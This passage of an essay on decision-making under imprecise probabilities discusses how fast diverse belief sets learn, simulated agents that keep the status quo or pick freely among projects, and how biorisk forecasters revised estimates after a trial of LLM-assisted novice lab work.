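The researchers call this the ambiguity dilemma, because a more diverse set of opinions represents ignorance better but learns more slowly. But much of the slowness comes from how stubborn the opinions are rather than how far apart they start. Another set could also start with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, but give each opinion the weight of one earlier toss instead of a hundred. After the same nine tosses, its range would be 0.80 to 0.90. This set might learn too quickly, since a single head would raise its lower limit from 0.01 to about 0.5. Even so, the game is better evidence against stubborn opinions than against imprecision in general.

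The setting also favours Stan, because the coin never changes and the players see thousands of tosses in each test. A company may get this much data from attempts to trick its classifier, but not from thefts of its model weights.

### Keeping the status quo or picking freely

How fast a company learns can also depend on what it does while its options are incomparable. *The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay entered in the EA Forum competition on DiGiovanni's work, tests this with simulated agents. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the person who submitted them reproduced the results.

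Each agent chooses 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth zero. The projects' true values come from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of them are harmful. Trying a project gives a noisy reading of its value. Two of the agents have the same imprecise beliefs, in which each project's expected value initially ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. One keeps to the safe option unless a project's lower expectation is above zero, much as Bewley's status quo rule requires. The other picks at random among the options that maximality permits.

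Over 300 runs, the agent that picked freely earned an average of about 670 and a precise agent earned about 661, but which of them earned more varied with the random seed. The agent that kept to the safe option earned nothing, because it never tried a project. The agent that picked freely started with eleven permissible options and had fewer than two by the hundredth choice.

The status quo agent's failure follows from the design, because its lower expectations start below zero and only trying a project could raise them. A company can get stuck in the same way if it refuses to pilot a safeguard until it has evidence that only a pilot would provide.

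Two differences may explain why imprecision did no harm here but did in the betting game. The decision rules differ, and evidence shifts the members' probabilities faster here. Given the noise in the readings, each member's prior for a project has the weight of only four observations, while the extreme members' priors in the betting game had the weight of a hundred tosses.

The essay acknowledges that the result depends on feedback. In a second simulation, an agent chose once between two actions and never observed the outcome. Over 200,000 trials, acting on an arbitrary best guess did no better than tossing a coin. This setup is closer to the position of a company choosing between safeguards against a catastrophe that may never happen.

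In a third model, an agent chooses between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one. The familiar option yields 1 per step. The unfamiliar one yields 2 per step if it turns out well. If it turns out badly, the agent loses 50 once and then returns to the familiar option. With 10 steps, trying the unfamiliar option is worthwhile only if the probability that it turns out well is above 0.84. With 100 steps the threshold is 0.34, and with 500 it is 0.09. An agent whose range for that probability is 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore try it if there are 500 steps, because trying is better under every distribution in the set.

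DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also objected that nobody knows how many steps remain, and that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine whether an action does good or harm. These objections matter less for a company deciding whether to pilot a screening system, because it knows roughly how long it would use the system and can limit the damage by starting with a few customers.

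### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

People's ranges can also narrow in practice, as they did among the biorisk forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues. Before the results of a laboratory trial were known, 77 experts and superforecasters predicted them and estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use LLMs from mid-2025.

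The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the middle half of the estimates covered a notably narrower range.

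A company whose experts converge like this should find out why. The forecasters saw the results and the other forecasts together, so the study can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of wanting to agree. If people move towards the group without learning anything new, the narrower range understates the uncertainty that the evidence leaves. A company could separate the two effects by showing its experts the result first, recording their new estimates, and only then showing them everyone else's.

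Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a future trial would change people's estimates of the outbreak risk. If 5% of the internet group and 25% of the LLM group completed the tasks, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the LLM group did, it would be 1.3%. A company can ask its experts the same kind of question about *p* before it pays for a study. It needs each expert's answer, because the median can cross 0.417 or 0.625 while some experts stay on the other side. If no plausible result would bring everyone to the same side, the study probably won't settle the purchase.

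The forecasters expected only 7% of the LLM group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. But AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weaker evidence about today's models than about the ones it tested. Updating on an old result accounts for such changes only if the members' distributions already include the possibility that conditions change. Otherwise, the company has to widen the range itself as the evidence ages.
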